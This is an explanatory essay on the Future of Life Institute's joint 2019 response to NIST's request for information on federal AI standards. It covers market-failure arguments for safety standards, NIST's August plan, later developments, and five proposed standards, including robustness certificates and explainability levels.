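# The Future of Life Institute's 2019 response to NIST on federal AI standards

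## The executive order, NIST's request and the groups that answered together

In the spring of 2019, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, asked the public how federal agencies should take part in developing technical standards for artificial intelligence. A technical standard is a document that sets common rules, guidelines or characteristics for products or processes, such as how to test a fire sprinkler or how two computers exchange data. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) replied on 6 June. FLI is a non-profit organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that supports research and initiatives to safeguard life as new technologies develop.

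FLI signed its 16-page response letter, *RFI: Developing a Federal AI Standards Engagement Plan* (2019), with the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford, the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at Berkeley and two researchers at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The group argued that the market would supply too few standards for AI safety, by which it meant research on specifying what AI systems should do, overseeing them and making them robust. It also offered five ideas for standards.

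### The order behind the request

NIST was acting on instructions in Executive Order 13859, which President Trump signed on 11 February 2019. The order appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, as *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Much of it concerns research budgets, federal data, computing time and worker training. Standards first come up in its principles, under which the United States must drive the development of appropriate standards and lower the barriers to safe testing and deployment, so that new AI industries can form and existing industries can adopt the technology. Under a later objective, standards should also make systems less vulnerable to attack and reflect federal priorities for innovation, public trust and public confidence.

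Section 6(d) of the executive order gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, 180 days to issue a plan for federal engagement in standards "in support of reliable, robust, and trustworthy systems that use AI technologies". The plan had to set out the government's priority needs for standardisation, the standards bodies that agencies should join to build US technical leadership, and the opportunities for and challenges to that leadership.

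Safety is not on that list. "Reliable, robust, and trustworthy" could easily cover it, but anyone who wanted safety research in the plan had to argue for it in an exercise whose declared purpose was American leadership. So the signatories of the joint response defined leadership as committing to standards that were technically sound and helped sustain a worldwide market for trustworthy AI. They added that staying ahead in the technology was not enough.

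### What NIST can do, and who writes US standards

NIST is a non-regulatory agency within the Department of Commerce, so it cannot order AI companies to do anything. It also has no control or oversight over other agencies' standards work, according to the *StandardsPortal* page *U.S. Standards System*. NIST's *Key Federal Law and Policy Documents* describes the agency's role under the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 as guiding agencies, promoting the use of standards from outside government, coordinating with federal, state and local bodies, and reporting progress to the White House budget office every year.

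NIST has staff on standards committees. James Olthoff (2022), in *Setting the Standards*, testimony to a House subcommittee while he was performing the duties of NIST's director, put the number at nearly 570 technical staff, over a quarter of the technical workforce, in more than 300 standards organisations. NIST can also bring companies, academics and agencies together when a field of national importance is not organising itself quickly enough. A plan from NIST is still advice, so the joint response addressed its practical proposals to the federal government at large and warned that some might need an act of Congress.

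These limits follow from the way the country makes standards. Private organisations write most of them. Olthoff described the system as bottom-up and industry-driven, with hundreds of standards developers, including professional societies and industry associations, and with government experts taking part as equals. The result is typically a voluntary consensus standard, which interested parties agree on in an open process and which nobody has to follow unless a law or contract requires it. But by Olthoff's figures, federal regulations contain more than 24,000 references to over 8,000 consensus standards, and such a reference can turn a voluntary standard into a legal requirement.

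Circular A-119, a policy of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), sets the rules for agencies. Its 2016 revision, *Federal Participation in the Development and Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards*, requires them, in regulation and procurement, to use voluntary consensus standards rather than standards unique to the government, unless doing so would be unlawful or "impractical". An agency that uses a government-unique standard instead must report its reasons to OMB.

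A standard qualifies only if it comes out of a process with five attributes:

- openness to interested parties;
- balance, so that no single interest dominates the decisions;
- due process, including adequate notice and enough time to review drafts;
- an impartial route of appeal;
- consensus, which OMB defines as general agreement but not necessarily unanimity.

A formally open standards process does not fund the time people need to take part. OMB tells agencies to consider whether fees and ways of participating keep out small firms and public interest groups.

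The Circular also favors performance standards, which specify the required result and leave the method open. For a fire door, a performance standard would specify how long the door must hold back a fire, while a prescriptive standard would specify its material and thickness.

The Center for the Governance of AI and its co-signatories called current policy adequate and backed its preference for performance standards, arguing that prescriptive requirements could stifle innovation. The Circular creates no general preference for international standards over national ones, but the signatories wanted the plan to put international standards first. They expected that leading US laboratories would then join the international bodies and improve their work.

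The group's other point concerned the word "impractical". It said that if agencies took a full part in international work and still found the resulting standards inadequate, the United States should be willing to develop additional ones for the safe and ethical use of AI. The Circular gives this some support, since its definition of "impractical" covers a standard that would be inadequate or ineffectual for an agency's mission. An agency with a safety mandate could reject a weak consensus standard on that basis, but it may not want to, given the paperwork and the general policy against government-unique standards.

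### From February to August

A request for information (RFI) is a public notice in which a US agency asks anyone interested to answer questions before it acts. NIST published this one in the Federal Register (2019) on 1 May, 79 days into its 180-day period. It had 18 questions in three groups. Questions 1 to 8 covered which AI standards existed or were in development, which ones the field still needed, and what would advance trustworthiness, NIST's umbrella term for properties such as accuracy, reliability, security, explainability and safety. Questions 9 to 12 covered what US leadership in AI standards should look like and how to achieve it. The last six covered the government's own needs, priorities and actions.

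The original deadline was 31 May. On 30 May NIST held a workshop in Gaithersburg, Maryland, which it hoped would produce an annotated outline of the plan. About 215 people attended in person and another 210 by webcast. After several interested parties asked for more time, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Standards* (2019), a notice of 4 June, extended the deadline to 10 June. The joint response is dated 6 June, four days before the new deadline.

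NIST issued its draft plan on 2 July and announced in a press release that it would take comments until 19 July. It later reported that more than 40 organisations had commented. The coalition proposed changes to the draft on the last day, in the Center for the Governance of AI's *Comment Template for Draft Plan for Federal Engagement in Developing Technical Standards* (2019). NIST submitted the final version, the August plan, on 9 August, one day before it was due. In each round, the agency had only about three weeks between the close of comments and the next text to consider the filings, some of which, like the joint response, included a reference list and an appendix.

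### The signatories and the questions they chose

The signatories said they had collaborated to draw on diverse expertise and to show where they agreed. None of the four institutions is a company or trade body.

The Center for the Governance of AI, then part of the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford, did research and policy work on reducing global risks from AI development. Peter Cihon, a research affiliate there, is listed first among the four contacts at the end of the letter. In the same year he published *Standards for AI Governance*, a technical report on using international standards to coordinate AI research and development globally. The joint response relies on the report in several places. FLI's contact was Jared Brown, its senior adviser for government affairs.

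The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity is a research hub at the University of California, Berkeley, that helps people and organisations anticipate information security problems. Its contact was Jessica Cussins Newman, a research fellow. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which spans Cambridge, Oxford, Imperial College and Berkeley, did not sign as an institution, but two of its scholars contributed. Haydn Belfield, an associate fellow, was the fourth contact. The other scholar, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had recently written a paper with Stephen Cave on bridging near-term and long-term concerns about AI. The group cited that paper when it argued that standards under development in 2019 could help with more capable systems later.

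They answered eight of the 18 questions: 3, 4 and 8 from the opening group, 12 on leadership, and 13, 15, 16 and 18 on the government's role. The argument about the market appears mainly under question 3, and the five proposed standards under question 8.

In Question 4, NIST asked what was already under development, and the groups responded with a list. The main international venue was SC 42, a committee that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) had set up jointly in 2017. It was still working on basic terminology, with publication expected in 2021. The engineers' association IEEE had projects on transparency, algorithmic bias and fail-safe design. The groups knew of very little for single industries beyond UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles from Underwriters Laboratories.

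In answer to question 13, they said that government specifically needs standards that help it explain automated decisions to the people affected and reduce bias, because public bodies use AI to provide services and administer criminal justice. On question 15, which asked whether to favour standards for one sector or for many, they chose cross-sector standards for safety, transparency, security and accuracy.

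NIST let respondents define "standard" as they liked. The group took its wording from Circular A-119 and extended it to cover industry best-practice guidelines, such as those then being developed at the Partnership on AI, an association of companies and non-profit groups. In the August plan, NIST adopted a stricter definition from ISO and IEC, under which a standard is a document that a recognised body has approved after reaching consensus. The difference matters because much of the early written guidance on AI safety was informal.

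### Ninety-seven comments

The RFI drew 97 comments. NIST's list of them, *Comments Received for RFI about Federal Engagement in Artificial Intelligence Standards*, includes about thirty companies, among them Amazon, Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Bank of America, AT&T and the insurer Anthem. At least a dozen more commenters were trade associations, representing software firms, carmakers, electrical manufacturers, mortgage bankers and others. Organisations that write or coordinate standards also commented, including ASTM International, SAE International and the American National Standards Institute.

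At most four of the 97 comments came from groups concerned with AI safety. These were the joint response, filings from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and OpenAI, and, on a generous count, one from the Partnership on AI, which had safety-critical AI among its themes. Civil liberties and disability organisations were about as scarce. They included the Electronic Privacy Information Center, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the World Institute on Disability.

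Many respondents had a commercial stake in standards, which fits the coalition's complaint that the concerns of private firms are a poor guide to which safety standards the field needs. But we can't tell from the numbers alone what NIST heard about safety, because consultation responses aren't votes, and carmakers and makers of medical scanners have long experience with safety standards.

### The shape of the August plan

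NIST's *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019) names nine areas on which work on AI standards should focus: safety, trustworthiness, risk management, terminology and concepts, data and knowledge, networking, metrics, the ways people interact with AI systems, and methods for testing performance and reporting the results. NIST judged that some standards were already available in every area except trustworthiness, where "available" means only that a standards body has approved something relevant. Elsewhere in the plan, NIST described safety, risk management and parts of trustworthiness, such as explainability, as being in their "formative stages" and said that they would especially benefit from research.

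The plan describes four levels of engagement that agencies can choose from. Monitoring means following a standards effort from outside. Participating means commenting and contributing, perhaps as an observer on a committee. Influencing means working directly with the main industry and international players and supplying expertise. Leading means convening the group, editing the standard or serving on the board of the standards body.

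NIST then made four recommendations to the federal government:

1. Strengthen knowledge, leadership and coordination on AI standards among agencies, with a Standards Coordinator to gather and share their needs.
2. Promote research on how to build aspects of trustworthiness into standards and related tools.
3. Support and expand public-private partnerships, including work on benchmarks and testbeds.
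4. Engage internationally to advance AI standards for US economic and national security needs.

The executive order called for the plan to identify the standards bodies that agencies should seek to join. NIST listed many bodies and their projects in an appendix but deliberately prioritized none, reasoning that federal policy lets each agency choose based on its own needs and that new standards initiatives keep appearing. NIST also suggested lead agencies for some of its recommended actions, including the Department of Commerce and the National Science Foundation for research, but set no budgets or deadlines.

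## The argument for public support of AI safety standards

Private organisations write most standards in the United States, so a request for government help needs a justification. The Center for the Governance of AI, Future of Life Institute and Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (2019) gave an economic one in their joint response. They argued that companies would ask for too few safety standards, and that NIST would underestimate the need for them if it relied mainly on companies' concerns.

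### Why the market would supply too few

Companies develop and adopt standards when they benefit from doing so. Customers may insist on compliance. A company may also want a better reputation with regulators or the public, or protection from liability, since courts may defer to a recognised standard and insurers may take it into account. These incentives are strongest for things people buy and sell.

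Much AI safety work happens long before there is anything to sell. If a lab adopts a slow, careful procedure for checking its experimental models, no customer will ask for the procedure, because customers don't buy the experiments, and a competitor that skips the checks saves time. Companies will therefore show little demand for a standard on such checks, even if everyone would be safer with one. The Future of Life Institute concluded that the need would go unmet without "greater government involvement".

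The argument comes from *Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019), a report that one of the signatories' contacts had published two months earlier. The report divides standards by the incentives behind them. With "network standards", everybody gains from doing the same thing. A phone is more useful if it can call other makes of phone, so once a common standard exists, nobody has much reason to break it. "Enforced standards" deal with harms that fall on other people, such as pollution. Each company does better by ignoring the standard, whatever its rivals do, so the standard works only if an outside body checks compliance and rewards or penalizes companies accordingly.

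Cihon also separated standards for products from standards for how an organisation works. A safety standard for basic research faces several difficulties at once, because it governs a process, needs enforcement and is far from any sale. He thought such a standard "unlikely to develop without concerted effort from the AI community". His recommendations were mostly for AI labs and researchers, who he thought should learn how standards bodies work and join them. The joint response, which was submitted to a federal agency, gave the government a much larger role.

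There was some evidence for this in 2019. Cihon listed the international AI standards under development that January and classed three projects as enforced process standards. These covered student data, employers' data and the "nudging" of users, but not the safety of research. Of the leading AI organisations, only Google and Microsoft sat on the US committee that feeds into SC 42, the main international committee on AI. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) repeats the finding that AI standards work has concentrated on market efficiency and ethics, but it cites Cihon, so it isn't new evidence.

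One of Cihon's own examples complicates the argument by showing that companies sometimes pay heavily to reduce harm to others. ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, had more than 360,000 certifications in 171 countries in 2017, although certification can cost over $100,000 per facility. Cihon argued that companies did this because certification improved their standing with environmental regulators. AI labs had no comparable regulator in 2019, so the example arguably supports government involvement, but it also suggests that fairly light involvement might be enough.

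A rival explanation for the missing standards is that nobody knew what to put in them. OpenAI (2019), in its own filing to NIST, didn't blame weak incentives but wrote that technical experts did not yet agree on what would count as a standard for assuring an AI system's safety. If the problem is a lack of knowledge, the government should pay for research and testing, but fixing weak incentives would require it to change what companies gain or lose, which more research won't do. The joint response contains both kinds of remedy.

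The Center for Human Compatible AI at Berkeley, which recommended Cihon's report to NIST, came closer to making the economic argument. It wrote that profit, rather than side effects on people's welfare, drives companies. If the technology sector as a whole came to threaten Americans' well-being, multinational companies might have little short-term reason to raise the alarm. The center wanted stronger measures than the joint response did. It proposed requiring companies that deploy AI in the United States to publish an account of its possible harms, and requiring those with enough American users to commission outside studies of its effects on those users.

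### How the filings described long-term risk

The group used mild words for the risks that motivated much of its work. In the joint response, it wrote that "increasingly capable systems could pose serious risks", and that international standards could reduce possible dangers in the "long-term development" of the technology. The response did not describe those dangers or use the words "extinction", "catastrophe" or "superintelligence".

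Cihon had been blunter in April, writing that the risks of lax oversight and heated competition ranged from biased systems to "existential threats to human life". He cited *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on machines that far surpass human intelligence. The signatories didn't explain their restraint. They may have thought stronger language would seem out of place in an exercise about standards and US leadership. They also didn't need it, because the argument about incentives applies to any harm to people other than the company and its customers.

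The other two filings explain more, though neither mentions extinction. The Center for Human Compatible AI wrote that developers build AI systems to pursue a fixed objective, but people cannot specify their objectives fully and correctly, and the consequences could become much worse as machines grow more capable. It told NIST to anticipate AI systems as risky as research on making dangerous microbes more virulent. OpenAI described its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. It defined AI safety to include assurance that increasingly powerful systems would operate according to the human values their developers or operators had given them.

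FLI dropped the mild language two years later, when NIST was preparing a framework, ordered by Congress, for managing AI risks. In its *Response to the request for Information* (2021), FLI asked NIST to cover "catastrophic or even existential risks". It warned that powerful systems might endanger human life if their incentives diverged from what people intended, and asked NIST to invest more in safety research.

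NIST seems to have listened at first. In January 2022 the Future of Life Institute (2022) thanked the agency for a concept paper that covered unlikely but very damaging effects of AI and the need to align increasingly powerful systems, or make their goals match human intentions. The passage FLI quoted from the paper is nearly identical to a sentence in FLI's own 2021 filing. NIST then left the reference to catastrophe out of its first full draft, and FLI asked NIST to restore it. The final text, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), includes advice to safely stop developing and deploying a system where catastrophic risks are present.

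FLI still objected in *FLI Response to NIST* (2024) that a company could comply with the framework by recording a risk and deciding it was acceptable, even if other people would bear it. It wanted red lines that would halt a project, including for material risks of catastrophic harm, and wrote that "we cannot rely on AI companies to continue to self-regulate". This repeats FLI's economic argument from 2019 but reaches a much firmer conclusion.

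### What the group requested and what NIST put in the plan

The signatories wanted federal research money, data and computing time to favour safety, transparency, security and accuracy. They expected this to speed up the standards too, since some could not be written without the research. In its August plan, NIST also recommended research, including work on measuring trustworthiness and managing risk. But the plan included safety in a longer list of desirable properties and provided no funding.

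The most concrete request was for a National Testbed for AI within NIST. It would bring together expertise scattered across the agency's robotics, privacy and cybersecurity groups and lend datasets and computing power to academics and companies. OpenAI independently proposed an "AI Safety Testbed" with a computing cluster, a small robotics facility and a set of software tests open to everyone. Such tests might resemble one of OpenAI's research projects, which was building virtual worlds full of hazards where an AI agent had to complete a task without causing damage. Developers might one day have to run an agent through a standard set of these worlds before using it in a factory.

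NIST agreed that the country needed more testbeds. It described its existing evaluations, such as those for text search and emergency robots, as limited because each covered a single domain. It recommended testbeds in general but did not propose a national one.

The group addressed the problem of incentives most directly through procurement. It wanted the plan to signal that agencies would write standards into future contracts, including requirements for safety during research and development. Companies would then have a customer that wanted safety and a reason to join the committees drafting the standards. The group thought this could "partially address the possible market failure". The Center for Human Compatible AI also wanted the government to use its buying power. The Defense Department provided a precedent. According to Cihon, its managers can cite a systems engineering standard in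 a request for proposals, include it in the contract and then use it to judge the contractor's work.

NIST instead told agencies to be flexible in choosing standards for procurement and regulation, because the technology and the understanding of trustworthiness were changing quickly. This is sensible advice for a purchasing officer, but companies can learn very little from it about what the government will require in five years, so they have little reason to invest now.

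The group asked NIST to commit explicitly to work on international standards at ISO, IEC and IEEE. NIST did not favour any standards body, but it recommended promoting US priorities abroad and working with like-minded countries. The signatories also suggested that the United States consider bringing World Trade Organization disputes against countries that ignore international standards. Such disputes might help American exporters, but they would not fill the gap in safety research. Cihon had pointed out that the relevant trade agreement covers products and the processes for making them, so it can't spread standards for fundamental research.

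The two remaining requests concerned side effects of standards. The group predicted that compliance might protect companies from liability even where no law grants that protection, and that patent owners would profit when a standard required their technology. It asked the government to publish plain-language explanations of such effects. It also asked for technical assistance or training subsidies for small firms, because the cost of compliance can keep them out of a market. But it said the government should never weaken a standard to help them if the public needed the stronger version. The August plan contains neither proposal.

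NIST also did not take up the concern about more advanced AI. It discussed risks to individuals, communities and society, and wrote that the degree of risk should help determine which standards are necessary. It did not mention risks from systems more capable than those of 2019 in that discussion or in its recommendations.

### Private leadership and the timing of standards

In the joint response, the group wrote under question 3 that the market would neglect safety. But under question 16, it called the current policy of private-sector leadership "adequate" and expected US companies to have the expertise and resources to lead. It seems odd to leave companies in charge if they have too little reason to write safety standards.

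The remedies partly resolve this. Current policy determines who writes standards and how agencies use them, but it doesn't prevent the government from funding research, lending equipment, paying academics to attend committee meetings or buying only products that meet a standard. The government could change the incentives and still leave the drafting to private committees.

But most of the remedies don't change the incentives much. Research and testbeds make a good standard easier to write, but a company that would lose time by following it can still ignore it or argue for a weaker one. Paying academics and startups to take part might help counter those arguments. Procurement gives a new reason to comply only to companies that want to sell to the government. So "adequate" fairly describes the rules for taking part in standards work, but it overstates what those rules would achieve for safety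 in research.

Brookings (2024), in a report on the standards strategies of the United States, China and the European Union, warned that government engagement can undermine the bottom-up, research-driven and adaptive features that make the standards system effective. This objection applies only weakly to the joint response, because the group asked the government mainly to pay, test and buy rather than to write standards itself.

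NIST warned that if a committee starts writing a standard before enough people understand the technology, the standard may not fit its purpose and can impede innovation. AI safety looked vulnerable to this in 2019, because NIST considered safety standards to be in their formative stages and OpenAI saw no agreement on what they should contain.

NIST itself gave part of the reply when it warned that standards can also come too late. By then, companies have built their systems around an existing technology, and the dominant ones can resist change. Cihon argued for starting early because standards committees may become more contentious as countries and companies see how much money is at stake, as happened with mobile phone standards.

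Some standards don't require settled science. A lab can record what a system should do and which precautions it took before anyone knows which precautions work best. FLI made a related point in its 2021 filing. NIST had written that its new framework might omit aspects of trustworthiness that were not "sufficiently developed", and FLI answered that NIST should still tell companies about such risks, if only to say that they need more research. FLI thought ignoring an uncertain risk would be especially negligent if the harm could be irreversible and catastrophic.

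This works well for record-keeping and warnings but less well for the performance standards the group preferred. Those need an agreed way to measure the result, which didn't exist for much of AI safety.

### Where the requests stand in late 2026

NIST's main document on AI risk is still its voluntary 2023 framework, which the agency is now revising. In July 2025 the White House used its AI Action Plan to tell NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. None of these was among the Future of Life Institute's main concerns, but the instruction illustrates a drawback of relying on public support, since a new administration can change what the government supports.

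NIST has also been writing guidance for particular uses of AI. It released a preliminary draft on AI and cybersecurity and scheduled a workshop on it for January 2026. The website Tech Jack Solutions reported that in April NIST published a concept note on AI in critical infrastructure, such as energy and water.

A report on handling AI incidents, based on a workshop with more than 400 participants, came out in November. It covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions, according to NIST's announcement, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). A week later, NIST (2026) issued a draft classification of attacks on AI agents, with comments open until 18 December. Both announcements use the term "super intelligence (SI)", which the joint response had avoided. NIST appears to use it for AI systems in general, so the new term does not show that NIST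 has taken up the risks Bostrom wrote about.

NIST does some fundamental research of its own. In June 2026 it announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presented the proof as support for continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems (NIST, 2026).

The closest thing to the testbed is NIST's AI Technology Evaluation platform. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reported in July that it would provide exclusive data for grading models' performance in selected areas. This is part of what the group wanted from a testbed, which would also have lent data and computing power to outside researchers. Testing is also a task of NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the Commerce Department created in June 2025 by renaming the US AI Safety Institute.

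The government has also started to use its buying power. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only large language models that meet principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Those conditions apply to the answers a model gives, whereas the 2019 signatories wanted conditions on how companies carry out their research.

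## The five standards the response proposed

In question 8, NIST asked which standards would help make AI trustworthy. The Center for the Governance of AI, Future of Life Institute and Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity first recommended two existing documents: the AI principles that the United States and other OECD countries had recently adopted, and a draft checklist for developers from an expert group advising the European Commission. The checklist includes questions such as who the "human in control" is and how that person can intervene.

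The group then added five ideas of its own. Each takes a paragraph or two, and none is close to a draft standard. NIST adopted none of them by name in its August plan, although the plan's appendices list related projects and tools.

### Certificates for robust training

A machine learning model learns from examples, and it can give wrong answers with high confidence when inputs don't resemble those examples. Some inputs are "out of distribution", meaning they differ in kind from the training data. For example, a system trained on daytime photographs of roads might encounter fog. Other inputs are adversarial, meaning someone has altered them to make the model fail, often too slightly for a person to notice.

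The group proposed a certificate for systems whose developers train them to withstand such inputs and then test the result. The certificate would combine a mathematical guarantee with a standardised certification of the development process. The group cited two papers for the mathematics. In *Adversarially Robust Training through Structured Gradient Regularization* (2018), Roth and colleagues found evidence that attacks work by disturbing the relations between nearby parts of a signal, such as neighbouring pixels, and designed a training penalty to counter this.

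The guarantee itself is clearest in the other paper. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, trained models on deliberately worsened examples. For each training example, their procedure searches for the altered version that most increases the model's loss, a numerical measure of its error, after subtracting a charge for the size of the alteration. The model then learns from the altered version. They proved the following bound:

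$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;Z)]\;\le\;\gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}_{\hat P_n}[\phi_\gamma(\theta;Z)]+\epsilon_n(t)$$

The left side is the worst average loss over all data distributions within a set distance of the one that produced the training data. The symbols have these meanings:

- $Z$ is an example, $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and $\ell(\theta;Z)$ is the model's loss on that example.
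- $P_0$ is the distribution that produced the training data, $P$ is any other distribution, and $\mathbb{E}_P$ is an average over $P$. The supremum, $\sup$, is in effect the largest value.
- $c(z,z_0)$ is the cost of altering example $z_0$ into $z$. $W_c(P,P_0)$ is the lowest average cost of turning $P_0$ into $P$, and $\rho$ is the greatest such distance that the guarantee covers.
- $\hat P_n$ is the set of $n$ training examples, each with equal weight.
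- $\gamma$ is the charge per unit of alteration, and $\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_0)$ is the largest value of $\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma c(z,z_0)$ over every possible $z$.
- $\epsilon_n(t)$ is an allowance for having only $n$ examples. The bound holds with a probability of at least $1-e^{-t}$, where the developer chooses $t$.

Suppose that $\gamma$ is 2, $\rho$ is 0.05 and there are three training examples, with these invented losses:

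| Example | Loss before alteration | Loss after the worst alteration | Cost of the alteration | Loss minus 2 × cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 (no alteration is worth its charge) | 0 | 0.1 |

The last column averages 0.3, and $\gamma\rho$ adds 0.1. If the allowance is 0.05 (with only three examples it would really be far larger), the bound is 0.45, compared with an average loss of 0.1 on the model's training data. With $t$ set to 3, the developer could state with about 95% confidence that the average loss would not exceed 0.45 on any distribution within the chosen distance.

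The method also did well in experiments. Sinha and colleagues trained software to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 400 steps and then changed the physics. Under much stronger gravity, the ordinary version lasted 190 steps on average and the robust version lasted 398. On a standard test of recognising handwritten digits, robust training left accuracy at 99% or more but took five to ten times as long as ordinary training.

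The guarantee limits only the average loss, so a model can satisfy it and still fail disastrously on a rare input. The usual version covers alterations to the input but not to the correct answer. The efficient method also requires a loss that varies smoothly with the input, which rules out networks built from ReLUs, a very common component. The allowance $\epsilon_n(t)$ grows with the model's complexity. Sinha and colleagues warned that the bounds might be too large for practical use where security is critical, and today's models are far larger than theirs.

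The group wrote that a certificate would support deployment in situations "far from what has been trained on". The biggest problem with this is that Sinha and colleagues promised only small to moderate robustness. Their bound gets weaker as the allowed alteration, $\rho$, grows, and for large alterations they described the method as just another heuristic. So the cited mathematics supports a certificate against slight tampering, but not the broader assurance the group wanted.

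In an appendix to the August plan, NIST listed several robustness tools that commenters and agencies had mentioned. One of them, CROWN, certifies the robustness of neural networks, including those with ReLUs, but NIST did not propose a certificate. When the Future of Life Institute wrote to NIST, SC 42, the ISO and IEC committee on AI, was already preparing a report on assessing the robustness of neural networks. The committee published the report in 2021 and followed it in 2023 with ISO/IEC 24029-2, a standard on using formal methods, or mathematical proof, for such assessments. ISO/IEC 24029-2 is probably the consensus standard closest to the proposal, though it describes how to assess a network's robustness without setting a required level.

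### Levels of explainability

The second idea was a common scale for how well people can explain an AI system's behaviour. The group cited no research for it but suggested four factors:

- who can understand the explanation: the end user, any trained machine learning researcher, or only the original developer;
- how much of the behaviour the explanation accounts for;
- how easily someone can get it, from a simple query at one extreme to complicated reverse engineering at the other;
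- whether it reveals what the algorithm actually did or is a rationalisation produced afterwards.

These factors can conflict. Suppose a bank's neural network refuses a loan, and a second program immediately gives the applicant a sentence about their debts. The applicant can understand the sentence, but it may have little to do with how the network reached its decision. A researcher who spends a month examining the network may find a more accurate explanation that the applicant couldn't follow. A single score would have to weigh speed and clarity against accuracy, and the group left open how to do that.

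NIST's August plan includes a comment from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, that supports the basic idea. The center pointed out that even if a law requires transparency, it is hard to judge whether a system complies without a standard that defines and measures transparency. NIST did not propose its own scale, but it listed P7001, the IEEE transparency project that the joint response had also mentioned.

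That project became IEEE 7001-2021, which IEEE published in March 2022 and offers for free (IEEE, 2022). It applies to robots and vehicles, and to software such as medical diagnosis systems. According to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, the standard sets out five levels of transparency for each group of stakeholders, from minimally acceptable to stringent. The groups in the draft were users, the general public and bystanders, safety certification agencies, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses.

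It makes sense to use separate scales for the different people who need an explanation. A care robot could score well for an accident investigator who can read its logs and badly for a patient who can't. IEEE 7001 is the closest match to any of the five proposals, but work on it began before the group wrote to NIST, so it can't have come from the proposal.

ISO and IEC published a technical specification on explainability, TS 6254, in 2025. It covers the aims and methods of explanation, so it is more a guide than a scoring system. Researchers still sort explanations by reader. *LLM-FACETS* (2026), a framework for evaluating large language models, distinguishes technical experts, subject experts and compliance officers. For example, an engineer gets the probabilities the model assigned to each piece of text, while a compliance officer gets an audit trail.

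### Explanations in the vocabulary of a field

The third idea was a standard way to express explanations in words that people in a given profession already use. It relied on ontologies, formal vocabularies that define the things in a field and how they relate. Standards bodies would write a general connecting ontology, and each industry would add its own ontology to it. The group's examples were the Financial Industry Business Ontology and the National Institutes of Health's medical vocabulary, UMLS.

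The only research the group cited was a 2009 conference paper by Tobias Walter, Fernando Silva Parreiras and Steffen Staab about using ontologies to build specialised computer languages. The paper came from software engineering, some years before deep learning became widespread, and the group didn't explain how to apply it to a neural network, which is the hard part. A medical ontology can supply the term "lung nodule", but somebody still has to show that a pattern of activity inside the network corresponds to lung nodules rather than to something else, such as the brand of scanner.

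In the August plan, NIST included ontologies among its "knowledge" standards and named languages for writing them, such as the Web Ontology Language. It wanted tools for representing knowledge mainly so that AI systems could work together and make fewer inference errors. It did not link these tools to explaining a model's decisions to a doctor or banker.

Large language models have since made the vocabulary much less of an obstacle, because they can phrase an answer in a cardiologist's terms without a purpose-built ontology. But the explanation may still be false. For subject experts, such as a pharmacologist checking advice on drug interactions, *LLM-FACETS* recommends measuring whether the answer is grounded in authoritative sources. This is useful, but it doesn't check how the model produced the answer, which can be unknown even when the answer is well sourced.

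### A process standard for safe research

The group's fourth proposal was a standard for how people do AI research. Of the five, it was most closely tied to the group's argument that markets neglect safety in research. The group wanted this standard because, it wrote, existing work on safety standards focused on fail-safe design, borrowed from industries such as aviation, while AI could cause new kinds of problems during research and development as well as after release.

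One version was a checklist that researchers would complete before implementing a system. Its three headings, specification, robustness and assurance, came from a 2018 blog post by Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and DeepMind's safety team. *Safe Machine Learning*, the abstract of a workshop at the machine learning conference ICLR, cites the post and defines the terms. Specification means defining the system's purpose. Robustness means designing it to withstand disturbances. Assurance means monitoring, understanding and controlling what it does, before and during operation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has grouped safety problems under the same headings.

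The specification for an agent that tidies a company's files might be to delete exact duplicates and leave everything else alone. Under robustness, the researchers could record tests with damaged files and misleading file names. Under assurance, they could describe the activity log, who reads it and how that person stops the agent.

The checklist would show whether researchers had thought about these matters, but not whether their answers were good enough. The workshop organisers presented most of the field as open questions, including whether anyone could ensure that a trained system never fails catastrophically, or even put an upper limit on the probability of such a failure. A standard written in 2019 couldn't have set a credible pass mark for preventing such failures, but comparable records would have helped later researchers find out which precautions worked.

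The other version was a set of risk tiers. A standards body would define high-risk projects, or several categories of risk, and specify the precautions for each. This would spare small experiments from heavy procedures. But researchers would have to classify a project before they knew what the system could do, and a company would have an incentive to choose a low tier.

NIST may have overlooked the safety process standard because the summary at the start of the joint response's first section omits it. The summary instead lists "explainability with domain-specific language" as both the third and the fourth proposal, apparently a copying error. The safety process proposal does appear in full three pages later, and there is no evidence that the omission affected NIST's decision.

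NIST's August plan came closest to the proposal in recommending standards for monitoring and managing AI systems "throughout the entire product lifecycle". That lifecycle could include development, but fundamental research often has no product. The plan also listed IEEE's project on fail-safe design, the approach the group considered too narrow.

In December 2023, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary process standard for AI. It describes how organisations can set up a management system for AI, including policies, risk assessments and regular reviews. Outside auditors can certify compliance. Because the standard applies to organisations of every kind, it gives little guidance on which experiments a frontier laboratory should avoid or delay.

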